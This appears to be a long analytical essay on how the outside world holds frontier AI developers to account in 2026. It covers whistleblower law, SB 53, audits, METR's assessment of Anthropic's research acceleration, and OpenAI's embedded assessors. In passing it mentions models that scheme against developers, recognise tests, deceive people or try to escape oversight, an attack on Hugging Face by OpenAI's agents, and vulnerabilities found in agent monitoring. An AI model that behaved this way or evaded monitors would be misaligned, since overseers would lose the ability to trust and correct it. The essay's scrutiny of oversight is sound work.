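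That same month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to do so. The SEC had penalized a similar restriction in January, when it fined J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm $18 million because its settlements stopped clients from volunteering information to the agency. In October 2024 OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, which explains how to raise a concern and forbids retaliation.

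A company's own policy depends on the managers who apply it, and ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, while much of what worries AI researchers is legal. SB 53, the California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

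SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A sales engineer who found the same evidence would have to rely on older laws. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who take their evidence to a newspaper, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's exit papers.

### From verifiable claims to audits

In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for other people to test against evidence. "We tested this model for biological risks before our staff began using it" qualifies if somebody else can see the records, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test. To help others check such claims, they recommended outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, shared reports of incidents, and better ways to measure how much computing power a project used.

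Companies began with a modest form of outside assessment, having outsiders test a model shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside teams examined, among other things, how long the model could work alone and whether it deceived people or tried to escape oversight.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting AI systems that scheme against their developers, gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst dangers arise while a company is using a model internally, perhaps months before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested,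 so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Apollo adds that tests of the final model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI and founded an auditing institute, published *Frontier AI Auditing* with a large group of co-authors. They want auditors with deep access to confidential information to check a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against standards. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, auditors check continuously and can be confident in their findings even if the company is trying to deceive them.

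The level of an audit matters because an assessor who relies on documents chosen by the company can catch honest mistakes but will struggle to catch lies. The 2020 report was mostly about how honest developers could prove their claims. A top-level audit would also have to work when the developer is dishonest.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangements with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, changed quickly in 2026. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, mainly using information Anthropic supplied, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

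In Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. Anthropic did neither, which counts in its favour, but readers can't learn much from an unused veto when the review contains little to object to.

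On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms, following a promise Amodei made in September. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without a veto, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

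Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them publish their reasoning. This arrangement is sensible if the outsiders see the right things and the company doesn't remove too much from what they write. METR's first large assessment inside Anthropic tested both conditions.

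### How fast Anthropic's research had become

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discussed, among other dangers, what could happen if AI took over AI research. Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Most readers would have taken this to mean that the speedup was comfortably below 2.

METR saw a private version of the report, which was worded differently. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

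The number mattered because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the automation of research by AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic therefore had an interest in whether the estimate reached two.

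METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, staff numbers, use of AI and the scores of unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score to show how quickly it rises.

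Since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

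METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. This complicates the comparison with August, because in its public sentence Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared progress with the past. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2), which is still less than two. METR's November estimate alone therefore doesn't show that the August sentence was false.

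What Anthropic knew in August is better evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also judged that the report understated the acceleration, which seems right. Anthropic told the public which side of the threshold its best estimate was on, but not how close it was, although it had written this down for METR, so it is fairer to call its public account misleading than false.

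Anthropic can say in its defence that its central estimate was below two, and that it gave METR the document that made the criticism possible. A company set on hiding the acceleration would not have invited METR in. METR had also criticised the previous report, saying in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's February argument had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. Anthropic kept working with METR after that.

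The assessment also shows how little an assessor can do about what it finds. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the published version omits "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The omitted material included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it did not want to help other developers go faster. This is a genuine safety reason as well as a commercial one, so outsiders cannot easily object to any particular redaction. METR could at least say that Anthropic had made redactions and list their subjects, so readers know what kinds of information are missing.

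Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Halfway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a result. But OpenAI's superalignment pledge had raised the same question, and in both cases the company alone decided whether anyone would get an answer.

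Early in November, Anthropic told investors in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on the 5th. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and was speaking for herself, concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On the 10th, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's report or the securities lawyers may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have finished its own analysis.

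### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman had matched Amodei's offer in September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it is to examine | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
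| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); a further test of its monitoring was agreed in outline | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

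The subjects are well chosen. Bot Mutiny reports that in an earlier exercise, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

The access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also had to approve the people Transluce sent. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk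 to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks conversations with staff are important because "they tell you what you're missing".

All the assessors work under limits on publication, and OpenAI can ask them to delay it. The published terms show how this works in two cases:

- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where Apollo thinks some of the worst dangers arise. OpenAI may also ask it to redact non-public information.
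- Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo's rule about employees could prevent it from reporting rumors as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence a company would most want to suppress. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions of Apollo's work essential.

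Under the agreement with Transluce, unlike Anthropic's published terms, the complete report goes to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take a dispute there directly. The committee can halt a release, so an assessor who finds something alarming can tell people who can act on it, even if the public never hears of it.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased that OpenAI invited credible critics when nobody was forcing it to, but says that it has not kept the promise Altman made in September. He also points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. A pilot can reasonably start small, but OpenAI has treated this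 promise much as it treated its computing-power pledge. It could have avoided the complaint by saying openly that the access Altman promised would come later.

### Whether the assessors are independent

METR's critics say it is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It accepts free use of the companies' models, for which other customers pay a lot of money. Some of its funding came through RAND from a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. The grant-maker's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

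Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with the government examiners who work inside large banks, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank can't remove its examiners. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Olson reports that industry sceptics thought METR's ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to competitors, though OpenAI has since chosen METR as one of its assessors. Some well-connected people in Washington were considering founding competing organisations.

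Some of these points are stronger than others. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, whereas ordinary auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit. It used the free tokens mostly to analyse data for the assessment, so they hardly count as pay. The donors' money reached METR only indirectly, through RAND, and Gyges admits to having no proof that anyone intended it to end up there. The social ties are more serious, because people go easy on their friends without noticing. But few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and most of those have worked or studied with someone at a leading company.

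METR deals with conflicts of interest by disclosing them. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of the team was discussing a job with the company, which made an offer that the person declined. METR published this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. An accountancy firm would probably have gone further and taken the person off the audit. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover conflicts and cooling-off periods, which is sensible because companies can easily hire the people who are judging them. Companies may also want to buy the whole organisation. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

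The best reply to the critics is that METR criticised Anthropic. It said that the August report understated the acceleration, and it made the redactions prominent, although it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions. This is good evidence, but the main finding, that AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, supports what Amodei had been telling governments since September. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed Anthropic and helped none of its arguments, such as that a model was too dangerous to release on the announced date.

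METR would still depend on permission even if its staff knew no one at Anthropic. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that assessors "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She would add measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a legal duty to fix what the assessors find. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators. Companies could then no longer end the checks on their own, but the bill would still need to specify what happens when a model fails.

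Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and Elon Musk suggested that AI companies test one another's models. Rivals would not be too lenient, but they would gain from exaggerating each other's faults, and few companies would want to show a competitor an unreleased model.

### When a false statement about safety is illegal

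SB 53 gives some of the companies' promises legal force. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

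The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a company is following its framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This leaves companies considerable room to defend statements such as Anthropic's sentence about the factor of two. A prosecutor could argue that the sentence was misleading, but Anthropic could answer that its central estimate was below two and that METR agreed the risk was low.

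A developer would break this law, and not just a promise, if it gave the public a new frontier model and published the safety report weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law exempts models that a company shares mainly for development or testing, but a free release to everybody would stretch that exemption.

But SB 53 enforces a framework only as long as the company keeps it in place. A developer can weaken its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law would have helped someone who caught the company breaking the pledge, but it didn't stop the company from dropping it.

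The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had put the model in its high-risk category for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted on its own against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, which is an awkward defence because OpenAI wrote the framework. Vague drafting can thus protect a company even when a promise is enforceable. A watchdog's accusation also can't lead to a fine unless the attorney general takes up the case.

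The maximum fine of $1 million is small for these companies. The Next Web reported that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in a single quarter, so the fine equals about eleven minutes of its revenue. Anthropic would probably worry more about damage to its reputation and the documents that a lawsuit might make public.

Companies can lose much more under securities law. People who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement was false or misleading about something a reasonable investor would care about, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its offering. If a false statement about safety were discovered in its registration statement and the shares fell by 10 per cent, buyers could claim up to about $8 billion. For other statements, such as blog posts, investors have to prove that the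 company deceived them deliberately or recklessly. OpenAI is still private, but this rule on deliberate or reckless deception covers its share sales too.

This gives a company good reason to be precise about its risks with investors, but less reason to be precise elsewhere. It may explain why Anthropic was more forthcoming about the threshold in its filing than it had been in August. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague boasts, such as that safety is a top priority, because no reasonable investor relies on them. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by replacing a checkable promise with a vague one.

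The SEC has punished exaggerated claims about AI, though the early cases did not involve catastrophic risks. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had overstated how they used AI. The same principle would cover a developer that falsely told investors it had run safety tests, but not one that honestly described a terrible risk and went ahead. Securities law protects investors, so bystanders harmed in a catastrophe would have to rely on other laws.

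Legislators can also obtain evidence that assessors have seen but can't publish. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. The agreement between Anthropic and METR lets Anthropic decide what the public sees, but it doesn't bind Congress. A committee could read the forecasts in private, which would address the company's concern about helping its competitors, and judge whether Anthropic had told the public enough.
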